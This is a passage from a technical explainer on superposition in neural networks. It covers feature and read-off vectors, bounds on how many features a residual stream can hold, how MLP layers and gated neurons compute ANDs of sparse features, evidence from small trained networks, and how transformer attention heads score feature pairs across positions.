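This makes normalisation a mildly nonlinear step. Every linear reading $g$ of two bits satisfies $g(0,0) + g(1,1) = g(1,0) + g(0,1)$, which is why no linear reading equals their AND. In the stream $(b_1, b_2, 1)$, the third coordinate is constant. Dividing by the vector's length makes it 1 when both bits are 0, 0.71 when one is 1 and 0.58 when both are. The left side of the equation is then 1.58 and the right side 1.41, so the normalised constant contains a small AND term. If other features add 99 to the squared length of the stream, the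 gap shrinks to less than 0.01% of a single reading. A component in a wide stream with many features present can therefore compute little through normalisation.

### Feature vectors and read-off vectors

Suppose the stream is exactly the sum of its feature vectors, $x = \sum_j f_j u_j$. Reading feature $i$ with the vector $r_i$ then gives

$$r_i \cdot x = f_i\,(r_i \cdot u_i) + \sum_{j \ne i} f_j\,(r_i \cdot u_j).$$

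The reading is accurate if $r_i \cdot u_i$ is close to 1 and the other dot products are close to 0. Dot products between two feature vectors don't appear in the formula, so they don't have to be small.

In the earlier example of "cat" and "happy" from Garg and colleagues, the feature vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ overlap, but the read-off vectors $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$ separate the features completely. When both features are present, the stream is $(1.6, 0.8)$, and the readings are $1.6 - 0.6 = 1$ and $0.8 \times 1.25 = 1$.

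Separating the features amplifies noise. Both read-off vectors have length 1.25, so they magnify noise 25% more than a vector of length 1 would. The noise increases as the feature vectors move closer together, because the read-off vectors must be longer. If the feature vectors' dot product were 0.99 instead of 0.6, the read-off vectors would need a length of about 7.

Garg and colleagues give an extreme example. They form the feature vectors by adding a large multiple of one shared vector to each of the nearly perpendicular vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$, and the read-off vectors by adding a large multiple of a different shared vector to each $c_i$. All the feature vectors then point in almost the same direction, and each is almost perpendicular to its own read-off vector, yet the readings can be as accurate as desired if the stream has enough dimensions. These arrangements require long vectors.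 If all feature vectors and read-off vectors have length 1 and the error is close to zero, each feature vector must nearly coincide with its read-off vector, and different features must have nearly perpendicular vectors.

A researcher therefore needs the feature vector to add a feature to the stream and the read-off vector to detect it. Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break activations down into a small number of active features, learn both. Their encoder weights act as read-off vectors and their decoder weights as feature vectors. Garg and colleagues note that this has caused confusion about which set gives a feature's "true" direction. They say that a feature has both vectors and that the two can differ.

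The accuracy of a read-off vector is also a poor guide to how much of the activation vector a feature takes up. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed small networks a scrambled version of two numbers. In networks with random weights, a linear reading recovered both numbers almost perfectly once the network was about 100 neurons wide, but linear functions of the two numbers accounted for about 20% of the variance in the activations. The same functions accounted for 99% of the variance in networks that were trained to recover the numbers, with a penalty on large weights.

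### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues study how many features a stream can hold if components must be able to read them. Let $m$ be the number of features, $k$ the largest number present at once and $d$ the number of dimensions. They compare two requirements. In both, the stream is a sum of feature vectors, and a decoder must recover every feature value to within $\varepsilon$ for every combination of up to $k$ features with values between −1 and 1.

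| Decoder | Dimensions that suffice | Dimensions that any arrangement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | about $k \log(m/k)$ | – |
| Linear | about $k^2 \log m$ | about $\dfrac{k^2}{\log k}\log\dfrac{m}{k}$ |

These formulas give growth rates and omit constant factors, which in the linear case depend on $\varepsilon$. The lower bound assumes that $m$ is large compared with $k$. The quantity $k^2 \log m$ grows slowly with the total number of features, $m$, since squaring $m$ only doubles it. It grows much faster with $k$, the number of features present at once, and quadruples when $k$ doubles.

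The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, a field that studies how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. One method, basis pursuit, picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values from all lists of feature values that would produce the observed vector. With suitable feature vectors, this list is exactly correct. A component can't solve this optimisation problem with one matrix multiplication. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out similar step-by-step methods, so several layers together might recover a feature that no single reading can. It is unknown how far language models do this.

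Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that, for sparse features that occur in sufficiently varied combinations, nonlinear recovery is enough to determine what the features are. Any other exact description of the activations with fewer features in total must use at least twice as many of them on some input.

**Why $k^2 \log m$ dimensions suffice.** Choose each coordinate of each feature vector at random to be $1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, and use the same vectors to read. Every vector has length 1. The dot product of two different vectors is an average of $d$ random signs, and the probability that its size exceeds $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. There are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds $\mu$ is less than $m^2 e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. This is below 1 once $d$ exceeds $4\ln m/\mu^2$, which means that some choice of signs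 keeps every dot product within $\mu$. At most $k$ features interfere with any reading, so the error is at most $k\mu$. Setting $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ gives

$$d \approx \frac{4k^2 \ln m}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

**Why a linear reader can't do much better.** The proof has to consider the dot products $r_i \cdot u_j$, not just the overlap between crowded feature vectors, because that overlap can be harmless, as with "cat" and "happy". Garg and colleagues arrange these dot products in an $m \times m$ matrix whose diagonal entries must be close to 1. Since all the vectors have $d$ coordinates, the matrix has rank at most $d$. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank.

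If $d$ is too small, then every group of about $m/4k$ features contains a pair in which one feature's read-off vector and the other's feature vector have a dot product larger than $\varepsilon/k$ in size. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that some read-off vector picks up a contribution larger than $\varepsilon/k$ in size from each of at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these contributions have the same sign. When only $k$ features with same-sign contributions are present, the interference adds up to more than $\varepsilon$ in size, and the reading fails.

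The factor $k^2$ comes from this worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. With random signs, much of it cancels, and the total grows like $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. Vompa uses this to show that if the feature vectors are random, about $k \log m$ dimensions are enough to read a set of features chosen independently of them with high probability, though reading will still fail for some other sets.

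For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, with an error below 0.5, the worst-case construction above allows any four features to be present at once. Vompa's formula, assuming no noise, allows 26 with a 99% chance of success. The proofs guarantee these figures, but the true limits may be higher. Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative. The theorem assumes that feature directions are uniformly random, which Vompa acknowledges is not guaranteed in a language model.

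*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the formulas for the two decoders to a million features, 100 of them present. It calculates that nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, and notes that a typical stream of 4,096 dimensions lies between the two. But the calculation drops large constant factors. In the same case, with an error of 0.5, the worst-case construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions and Vompa's formula gives about 15,000. The comparison therefore shows how differently the two requirements grow, but not whether a particular model's stream is wide enough.

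### What a bias and an activation function add

An MLP neuron adds a bias to its reading and applies a nonlinear function. Garg and colleagues prove that this barely relaxes the limit, provided that the function never decreases and each feature has one neuron to detect it. If $\mathrm{ReLU}(r \cdot x + c)$ is positive whenever a feature is present and zero whenever it is absent, then $r \cdot x$ must be higher when the feature is present, so the feature was already linearly separable. Separating present from absent for all $m$ features has the same lower bound on the number of dimensions as reading their values, so the nonlinearity doesn't change how that number grows.

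This seems to conflict with the toy models of superposition, where networks stored more features than dimensions only if they had a ReLU. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) analyzes the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. Their feature vectors are 1 and −1, so the stream is $x = f_1 - f_2$. The readings $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ are exact unless both features are present and cancel. If each feature is independently present 5% of the time, these readings explain about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear reading explains 50%, however rare the features are.

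The results are compatible because they use different standards. Garg and colleagues require a correct answer for every allowed combination, and here one combination always fails. Shi and colleagues average over inputs, and that combination is rare.

The two standards can give very different results. A bound in the survey implies that if $m$ independent features have equal variance, linear readings explain on average at most $d/m$ of a feature's variance. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.4%. Yet when only four features are present at a time, the worst-case construction keeps every linear reading within 0.5 of the true value, which is enough to tell present from absent. Each feature is present on about four inputs in a million, so its variance is tiny, while interference disturbs its reading on nearly all the other inputs. A neuron with a bias of −0.5 sets all those disturbed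 readings to exactly zero. A bias and an activation function can thus greatly reduce the average error while hardly changing how many features a component can tell apart.

### When features occur together

The bound of $d/m$ assumes independent features, but features of text are often correlated. If two features always occur together, they can share one direction, and a linear reading recovers both exactly. More generally, if the values of $m$ features vary in only $d$ dimensions, a linear reading can recover all of them from $d$ dimensions. Each reading then includes interference from related features, but this interference is part of the correct value.

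*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* calls features linearly superposed if their vectors overlap but a linear reading still explains enough of their variance, and nonlinearly superposed if only a nonlinear decoder does. The paper studies both with small networks trained on Wikipedia text. Each input records which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. Each network compresses this input into between 200 and 1,000 dimensions and reconstructs it through a ReLU.

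The vectors for the twelve months formed a circle, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. No two of these vectors were at right angles, but a linear decoder still explained 98% of the variance. "Christmas" lay near "December", so a mention of "December" raised the reading for "Christmas". When a passage mentioned every month, the months' contributions to the "Christmas" reading nearly cancelled.

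Both ways of handling interference can work on the same word. The network reconstructed "Beatles" fairly well in ordinary passages but hardly at all when it was the only word in the input. In 81% of the passages that contained it, the other words improved its reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were linearly superposed, meaning that a linear decoder could explain at least half of their variance, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that threshold.

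Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, pushes networks towards the linear arrangement because that arrangement can use smaller weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires feature vectors of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. In the best linear arrangement, they add up to only the number of dimensions. Small networks trained with weight decay grouped words by meaning more strongly. Language models also group words by meaning, but these small networks only had to reproduce their input, not predict text.

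Readings that rely on familiar combinations of features may fail on unfamiliar ones. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", where "December" is absent. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with synthetic activations built from known features, withholding some combinations from training. With up to 500 features, linear probes were 83% accurate on the withheld combinations. A nonlinear method that had to learn the feature vectors reached 92%, and one given the true vectors reached about 97%. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, linear probes averaged 95.6% on eight text-classification tasks and the nonlinear method averaged 95.8%. But those tasks did not withhold any combinations, so they don't show how well linear readings of a language model work on new ones.

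## What an MLP layer can read and compute

An MLP layer can usually read every direction of the residual stream, with the same interference as any other linear reader. Its nonlinear function then lets it write new features into the stream, where later components can read them with a dot product.

### One neuron and two features

A neuron's output depends on the stream only through the dot product of the stream with the neuron's row. To combine two features, a neuron can use the sum of their read-off vectors as its row. In the earlier example, the read-off vectors of "cat" and "happy" were $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$, so a neuron for "happy cat" has the row $(1, 0.5)$ and the bias −1. The stream is $(1, 0)$ for a cat, $(0.6, 0.8)$ for something happy and $(1.6, 0.8)$ for a happy cat. The dot products are 1, 1 and 2, so after adding the bias the neuron outputs 0, 0 and 1.

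For any two features $a$ and $b$ with values 0 or 1, the arithmetic is the same.

| $a$ | $b$ | $a + b - 1$ | AND: $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | XOR: $a + b - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A later component can read the XOR in the last column without a second neuron. The layer adds its output to the stream, which still holds $a$ and $b$, so one dot product that weights $a$ and $b$ by 1 and the AND by −2 gives the XOR. Before the layer ran, the best linear reading was off by 1/4 for the AND and by 1/2 for the XOR. Every other yes-or-no function of two bits is also a weighted sum of $a$, $b$, their AND and a constant, so a single neuron makes all sixteen linearly readable.

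The bias can also filter out interference. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a + 2b - 3)$ gives the same AND, but it outputs zero unless the two readings add up to more than 1.5. A false reading of 0.4 for $b$ has no effect when only $a$ is present. But the neuron doubles any error in the readings when both features are present.

An MLP layer reads one position at a time, so whatever its weights, a neuron can combine "Golden Gate" with "Bridge" only after an attention head has copied information about "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge".

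### Gated neurons

In a gated MLP layer, like those of Ministral 3 and many other current models, a neuron with the input rows $g$ and $u$ outputs

$$h = \sigma(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x).$$

The function $\sigma$ is often SiLU, $\sigma(z) = z/(1 + e^{-z})$, which is similar to ReLU but smooth. If $g$ reads $a$ and $u$ reads $b$, the neuron outputs $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ when both features are present and 0 otherwise. An output weight of 1.37 scales the 0.73 to about 1, so the neuron computes the AND of the two features without a bias.

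Two gated neurons can multiply any two readings exactly, because $\sigma(z) - \sigma(-z) = z$. If one neuron uses the vectors $g$ and $u$ and the other uses $-g$ and $-u$, their outputs add up to $(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$. This also works for features with graded values. Interference affects a product differently from a threshold. If each reading is off by 0.1, the product is off by only 0.01 when neither feature is present, and by about 0.1 when only one is.

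### All pairs at once

A layer that used one neuron per AND could compute only as many ANDs as it has neurons. Hänni and colleagues, developing an idea from the 2024 notes, show that a layer can compute far more ANDs if few features are present at a time. Their test problem, universal AND, is to make the AND of every pair of $m$ inputs readable from the outputs of one layer.

Suppose first that each input has its own coordinate in the stream, so the inputs don't interfere with each other. There are 1,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons. Each input weight is 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, and every bias is −1. Each neuron then connects to about 100 random inputs, and outputs a positive number only if at least two of them are present. Any two inputs share about $10{,}000 \times 0.1^2 = 100$ neurons. The AND of inputs 1 and 2 can be read from the average output of the neurons that connect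 to both.

| Inputs present | Typical reading of "1 AND 2" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.01 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.1 |

When inputs 1 and 3 are present, a neuron that connects to inputs 1 and 2 receives 1 from input 1, and the bias cancels it. But about a tenth of these neurons also connect to input 3. They receive 2 and output 1, so the average output of all the neurons that connect to inputs 1 and 2 rises to about 0.1.

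With one neuron per pair, the layer would need 499,500 neurons instead of 10,000. The difference grows with the number of inputs. A million inputs form about 500 billion pairs, but if at most two inputs are present, 20,000 neurons are enough to keep every reading within 1/2 of the true value. This is possible because the probability that a given reading has a larger error falls exponentially with the number of neurons the two inputs share, while the number of readings grows only like a power of $m$. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error and a fixed number of inputs present, the required number of neurons grows only like a power of $\log m$.

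The scheme depends on few inputs being present at once. In the example with 1,000 inputs, if inputs 1 and 2 are absent but 30 others are present, a typical neuron receives a total of about 3 from them, and the reading of "1 AND 2" is about 2 instead of 0.

The same idea works for ANDs of $n$ inputs if the bias is $-(n-1)$ and the connection probability is higher, so that any $n$ inputs still share enough neurons. Any yes-or-no function of a few inputs is a weighted sum of such ANDs, so one layer can make all of these functions readable.

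### Inputs in superposition

In a language model, the inputs probably share dimensions. Each neuron's row is then the sum of the read-off vectors of its inputs, and it picks up interference from all of them. Suppose the stream has $d$ dimensions and the layer has $d$ neurons. Ignoring logarithmic factors, each input must connect to a neuron with probability of at least $1/\sqrt{d}$, or some pairs would share no neurons. A neuron then connects to about $m/\sqrt{d}$ inputs. A present feature adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ to the reading of each one, with a random sign, and together these errors come to about

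$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

This stays below 1 only if $m$ is below $d^{3/2}$, or equivalently if $d$ is above $m^{2/3}$.

The abstract of Hänni and colleagues' paper gives this figure of about $m^{2/3}$ neurons, but their theorem for one layer with inputs in superposition gives about $\sqrt{m}$. Both are upper bounds on the number of neurons needed, so they are consistent. The calculation above gives $m^{2/3}$ when the stream and layer have equal width, but it would allow $\sqrt{m}$ neurons if the stream were wider, with about $m^{3/4}$ dimensions. The exponent 2/3 also appears in the paper's theorem about deep networks, where each layer must pass accurate features to the next.

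### Random weights

Universal AND doesn't require carefully chosen input weights. Hänni and colleagues prove that a ReLU layer with random weights from a normal distribution also makes all pairwise ANDs readable. Four neurons are enough to show why:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)\big].$$

If both features are present, this is $\tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0 - 0 + 0) = 1$. If only $a$ is present, it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1 - 0 + 0) = 0$.

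In a random layer, the weights on two given features $a$ and $b$ have the same sign in about half the neurons. The read-off vector adds the outputs of those neurons and subtracts those of the others. If $b$ is absent, its weights don't affect any neuron's output, so the two groups have the same average output and cancel. If both features are present, weights with the same sign reinforce each other, so the same-sign neurons have a higher average output than the others.

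The error is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of inputs can grow like any fixed power of $d$, even when they are in superposition, but the number present at once must stay fixed. The theorem assumes that all stream vectors have nearly the same length; without that assumption, the construction takes three layers instead of one. The 2024 notes report a preliminary experiment in which a layer with 100 neurons was trained on universal AND, then its input weights were replaced with random ones and only the read-off vectors were trained. The errors were similar, but the notes describe this as weak evidence because there was no good standard for how small an error should be.

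### What multiplication adds

The notes give a stronger result for neurons that square their input instead of applying a ReLU. The AND of two bits is their product, so a reader can approximate it by multiplying two linear readings, $(r_i \cdot x)(r_j \cdot x)$. If all the read-off vectors $r_i$ lie in a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream, every such product is a weighted sum of products of two coordinates. There are only $64 \times 65/2 = 2{,}080$ of these, including squares. If the layer computes all of them, a later component can read the approximate AND of any two features with one dot product.

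In general, $d$ neurons can handle a subspace with about $\sqrt{d}$ dimensions. The number of nearly perpendicular vectors that fit in a subspace grows exponentially with its dimension, so the number of inputs can grow exponentially with $\sqrt{d}$. Two gated neurons can multiply any two readings, so gated layers can do the same with about twice as many neurons. The notes left open whether ReLU layers could match this. The theorem on random weights narrows the gap, but it still allows the number of inputs to grow only as a fixed power of $d$.

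### Error correction between layers

A deep network has to use the ANDs from one layer as inputs to the next, so errors would accumulate. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate AND layers with layers that only reduce errors. An error-correction layer assigns each feature a random set of about $\sqrt{d}$ neurons, each with a random sign. It reads every feature and adds its value, with these signs, to the inputs of the neurons in its set. Each neuron then rounds its total to the nearest whole number. One rounding step takes two ReLUs:

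$$3\left[\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(z - \tfrac{1}{3}\right) - \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(z - \tfrac{2}{3}\right)\right].$$

This gives 0 for any $z$ below 1/3 and 1 for any $z$ above 2/3, so 0.1 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1. Several such steps together cover the whole numbers from −2 to 2.

Rounding fails if the combined interference at a neuron exceeds 1/3, or if so many present features share a neuron that its total falls outside this range. The second failure is rare when few features are present. Keeping interference below 1/3 again requires $m$ to be below about $d^{3/2}$. Under that condition, a network of width $d$ can carry out $L$ steps of Boolean logic on $m$ features in $2L$ layers, failing on only a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. For $d = 4{,}096$, this limit on $m$ is about 262,144, although the omitted logarithmic factors could change it considerably.

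### How many ANDs a network can compute

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to prove a lower bound on the number of parameters a network needs to compute a particular list of $m'$ ANDs and pass them on, in order, in superposition. Each possible list requires different parameters, so the parameters must contain enough bits to specify the list. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs, and specifying one takes about 19 bits, so a list of 1,000 ANDs takes about 19,000 bits. At 8 bits per parameter, that is about 2,400 parameters, the size of a 49 × 49 matrix.

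In general, computing $m'$ features requires at least about $m' \log m'$ bits of parameters. If the matrices are square and each parameter has a fixed number of bits, $n$ neurons can therefore compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. The bound on bits holds for any activation function, and even if the network gives wrong answers on some inputs. Shi and colleagues stress that the limit on features depends on the assumptions about depth and parameters.

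Adler and Shavit also describe a network that nearly reaches the limit, with about $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons and a fixed number of layers. It makes no errors if at most two inputs are present. Allowing up to $v$ inputs multiplies the number of neurons by about $v\,2^v \log m$. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes the network's advantage over the $d^{3/2}$ features of Hänni and colleagues to the thresholds that the network applies after each stage.

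The method depends on how many ANDs each input appears in. For inputs that appear in few ANDs, the method assigns a random set of neurons to each AND and connects both of its inputs to that set. For inputs that appear in many, it assigns a set to each input, as in universal AND. Adler and Shavit report that later work by Adler, Dan Alistarh and Shavit found sets assigned to individual ANDs in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent.

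Universal AND is consistent with the limit, even though 20,000 neurons made 500 billion ANDs readable and $20{,}000^2$ is only 400 million. The layer computes the ANDs of all pairs, so its weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute. The read-off vector determines which AND is read. Newgas (2025) notes in *Compressed Computation* that these read-off vectors make the model effectively two layers deep. In a transformer, they have to be part of the weights of later components. An MLP layer can therefore make far more features readable than the rest of the model has parameters to read.

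### Neuron by neuron or AND by AND?

The universal AND construction can also be fully explained without mentioning superposition. Each neuron has a list of inputs, and its output is the number of them that are present, minus one, or zero if none are. In the example with 1,000 inputs, this description lists about 100 inputs for each of 10,000 neurons, or a million entries. Listing the 100 shared neurons for each of the 499,500 ANDs takes about 50 million entries. According to the 2024 notes, the neuron-by-neuron description can be simpler by this measure.

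According to the notes, the better description depends on what the lists contain and what later components read. If one neuron's inputs are all signs of a dog, and the model adds that neuron's output to its score for "dog", the neuron is the natural unit. If the lists look arbitrary and later components average over the neurons shared by two inputs, the ANDs are the natural units. The MLP layer's weights can be the same in both cases, so examining them alone can't show which description is better.

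### What small trained networks learn

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training produces them. Training seemed to have produced such weights in one small model. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, most of which were zero at any time. The network had a lower error than a simple baseline that computes 50 of the functions exactly and ignores the rest.

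Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to something else. The model stored its inputs along random directions in a stream of 1,000 dimensions, so reading one input picked up a little of the others. Its training target was $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and the stream already supplied an imperfect copy of $x$. The neurons could therefore reduce the error by correcting that copy. In effect, their target was

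$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the mixing matrix $M$ contains the interference. When Bhagat and colleagues removed $M$, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with $M$ fell back to the baseline as soon as they continued its training without it. The advantage also grew with the size of $M$, up to a point. These results strongly suggest that the network was fitting the mixing term instead of computing 100 functions with 50 neurons.

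Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, left out the mixing matrix and minimised the average fourth power of the error instead of the usual average squared error. A hundred errors of 0.2 are four times as bad as a single error of 1 under squared error, but only 0.16 times as bad under the fourth power, which therefore favours many small errors over a few large ones. The 2024 notes had already argued that squared error discourages superposition because it penalises many small errors too heavily relative to a few large ones.

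With the fourth power, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was 28 times lower than the baseline's. Each input had large weights to between five and seven neurons, and each neuron had large weights from ten to twelve inputs. To test whether these sets of neurons identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations of one input onto another input's neurons. The second input's output was always the largest. They also built networks from artificial sets of neurons with little overlap, using only three adjustable numbers, and came within 12% of the trained network's loss.

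This closely resembles the random sets of neurons in universal AND, but the network computes a function of each input separately, whereas universal AND combines inputs. The network also systematically outputs less than the true value, which reduces interference with the other outputs. No experiment on a network of 50 neurons can show whether language models learn anything similar, because language models are trained to predict text, which may favour different solutions.

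### What a claim of computation in superposition should specify

A layer can have a low average error and still be unreliable. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study how wide a stream must be for threshold neurons to read every pairwise AND correctly. Each AND has its own neuron, so the limit comes from the stream's width. The feature vectors are random, and $k$ of the $m$ features are present. Each neuron adds the readings of its two features and outputs "present" if the total exceeds a threshold, such as 1.5.

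The hardest cases are the pairs with exactly one feature present. The interference in their readings has typical size $\sqrt{2k/d}$ and causes an error if it exceeds 1/2. There are about $km$ such pairs, and the largest of that many random interference terms is about $\sqrt{2\ln(km)}$ times the typical size. Keeping the expected number of wrong ANDs close to zero therefore requires about $16k\ln(km)$ dimensions.

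Fewer dimensions are enough to make every AND correct on almost every input, because errors occur together. If the reading of one present feature is far too high, many ANDs that include it are wrong at once. Such inputs are rare, but they account for most of the expected errors. Li and colleagues' formulas are exact only in the limit of many features. For 20 features present out of a million, they give the following widths.

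| Requirement | Threshold of 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong ANDs close to zero | 5,400 | 3,400 |
| Every AND correct on almost every input | 4,700 | 3,200 |

The paper calls the geometry of the first requirement a ball and that of the second a box. The first requirement never needs more than about twice as many dimensions as the second. At widths between the two, the expected number of wrong ANDs can be enormous even though almost every input produces none. In one simulation, every AND was correct on all 4,096 sampled inputs, although the expected number of wrong ANDs was about $2.8 \times 10^{19}$. Conversely, the layer can make a mistake on most inputs even when the error rate per AND is below $10^{-21}$.

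Li and colleagues therefore ask anyone who claims that a layer computes in superposition to state which standard of correctness the layer meets. They recommend reporting how often all outputs are correct, how many are wrong when any are, and how close the correct ones came to being wrong. For example, the 50-neuron network trained with the fourth power has a low average error on each function, but its average loss does not show how often all 100 outputs are accurate at once.

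The formulas also assume that the stream contains only the features the neurons read. If those features make up a quarter of everything present, the required width quadruples. The formulas also hold only for typical inputs. If someone could choose the worst combination of features after seeing the feature vectors, the width would have to grow like $k^2 \log m$, as in Garg and colleagues' worst-case bound.

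We can't infer a particular mechanism from a narrow stream either. Li and colleagues describe a nonlinear encoding that needs only $2k$ dimensions and lets a separate threshold neuron read the AND of each pair of features. It may be impractical because it involves large numbers and small gaps between "present" and "absent", but it doesn't use the random sets of neurons that the constructions above rely on.

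## What the QK circuit can read when a head chooses where to attend

The QK circuit combines features from two positions, the query position $i$ and a key position $j$, into an attention score $s_{ij}$, whereas an MLP neuron can combine only features present at the same position. Softmax then compares the scores of all key positions, so only their relative values matter. This lets the QK circuit use some features that a dot product reads too inaccurately for an MLP layer to use.

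### Scores as sums over feature pairs

Let $M = W_Q^{\top}W_K/\sqrt{d_h}$. The score is then $s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} M x_j$, where $x_i$ is the query position's vector and $x_j$ is the key position's vector. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. It isn't linear in both together, since doubling both vectors multiplies the score by four.

If the stream at each position is a sum of feature vectors, the score splits into one term for every pair of features:

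$$s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\, \big(u_a^{\top} M\, u_b\big).$$

Each term is the product of the value of feature $a$ at the query position, the value of feature $b$ at the key position and a fixed weight for that pair. With 20 features present at each position, the score has 400 terms. The weights depend only on the head's matrices and the feature vectors, so a researcher who knows the feature vectors can calculate the weights without running the model.

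### Comparing features at two positions

The simplest choice is $M = r_a r_b^{\top}$, where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the read-off vectors of two features. The score is then $(r_a \cdot x_i)(r_b \cdot x_j)$. If both features take the values 0 and 1, the score is their AND, which is 1 if $a$ is present at the query position and $b$ at the key position, and 0 otherwise. The matrix has rank 1, so the test uses only one of the 128 dimensions of the head's queries and keys.

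The 2024 notes call such a pair a skip feature-bigram. A bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens, and "skip" means that other tokens may lie between the two. Here the pair consists of features instead of tokens.

A head can also test a XOR across positions. If a feature takes the value 1 when present and −1 when absent, the product of its values at two positions is 1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. A negative weight therefore gives the higher score to positions that differ from the query. If the values are 0 and 1 instead, the XOR is $a + b - 2ab$, where $a$ is the value at the query position and $b$ is the value at the key position. The term $a$ is the same for every key position, so it doesn't affect where the head attends. The rest is $(1 - 2a)\,b$, which again has rank 1. A bias can supply the constant that the query needs to form $1 - 2a$.

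Trained heads do learn to compare features in this way. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) trained a single head to retrieve a label from one of 16 positions. Each position had a hidden list of 1s and −1s, and the query had the same list as the correct position. The query and key positions encoded their lists along different random directions, so the head had to learn how the two sets of directions corresponded. It retrieved the right label about 99% of the time, including when the lists had more entries than the head had dimensions.

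### Ranking instead of reading

For a fixed query, the score is an ordinary dot product, $w \cdot x_j$ with $w = M^{\top}x_i$. The query position in effect chooses a read-off vector, and the head applies it at every key position. Two features $b_1$ and $b_2$ at a key position are therefore subject to the familiar equation

$$s(1,0) + s(0,1) = s(0,0) + s(1,1).$$

To attend to positions where exactly one of the features is present, the head would have to score each feature alone higher than both together and higher than neither. The scores for the two single-feature cases have the same sum as the scores for the other two cases, so this is impossible for any query and any weights. The head can do it only if an earlier MLP layer first writes another feature at the key position. If that feature is the AND of the two, the XOR is a linear function of all three, and the head can rank positions by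 it.

A head can attend to the AND without such help. Adding the two readings gives scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2, with the highest score where both features are present. No linear reading gets closer than 1/4 to the AND's value, but this one ranks the positions correctly. Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between attention weights, so scaling up the query and key matrices can make the choice as sharp as necessary. Multiplying every score by 10 widens the gap between the top two scores from 1 to 10, and the ratio between their attention weights becomes $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$. The table shows the attention weights in a text with one key position of each kind.

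| $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Score | Weight | Weight with scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.000000002 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.9999 |

On the key side, linear separability with a reasonable gap is enough, whereas an MLP layer that adds up many readings needs each one to be accurate.

However, a ranking is only relative, so if no position has both features, the head attends to the positions that have one. It can avoid this by giving some fixed position a score of 1.5, so that it attends there whenever no other position scores higher. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) describes a head that does this in Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. A token right after an apostrophe attends to the apostrophe, and all other tokens attend to the marker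 at the beginning of the text.

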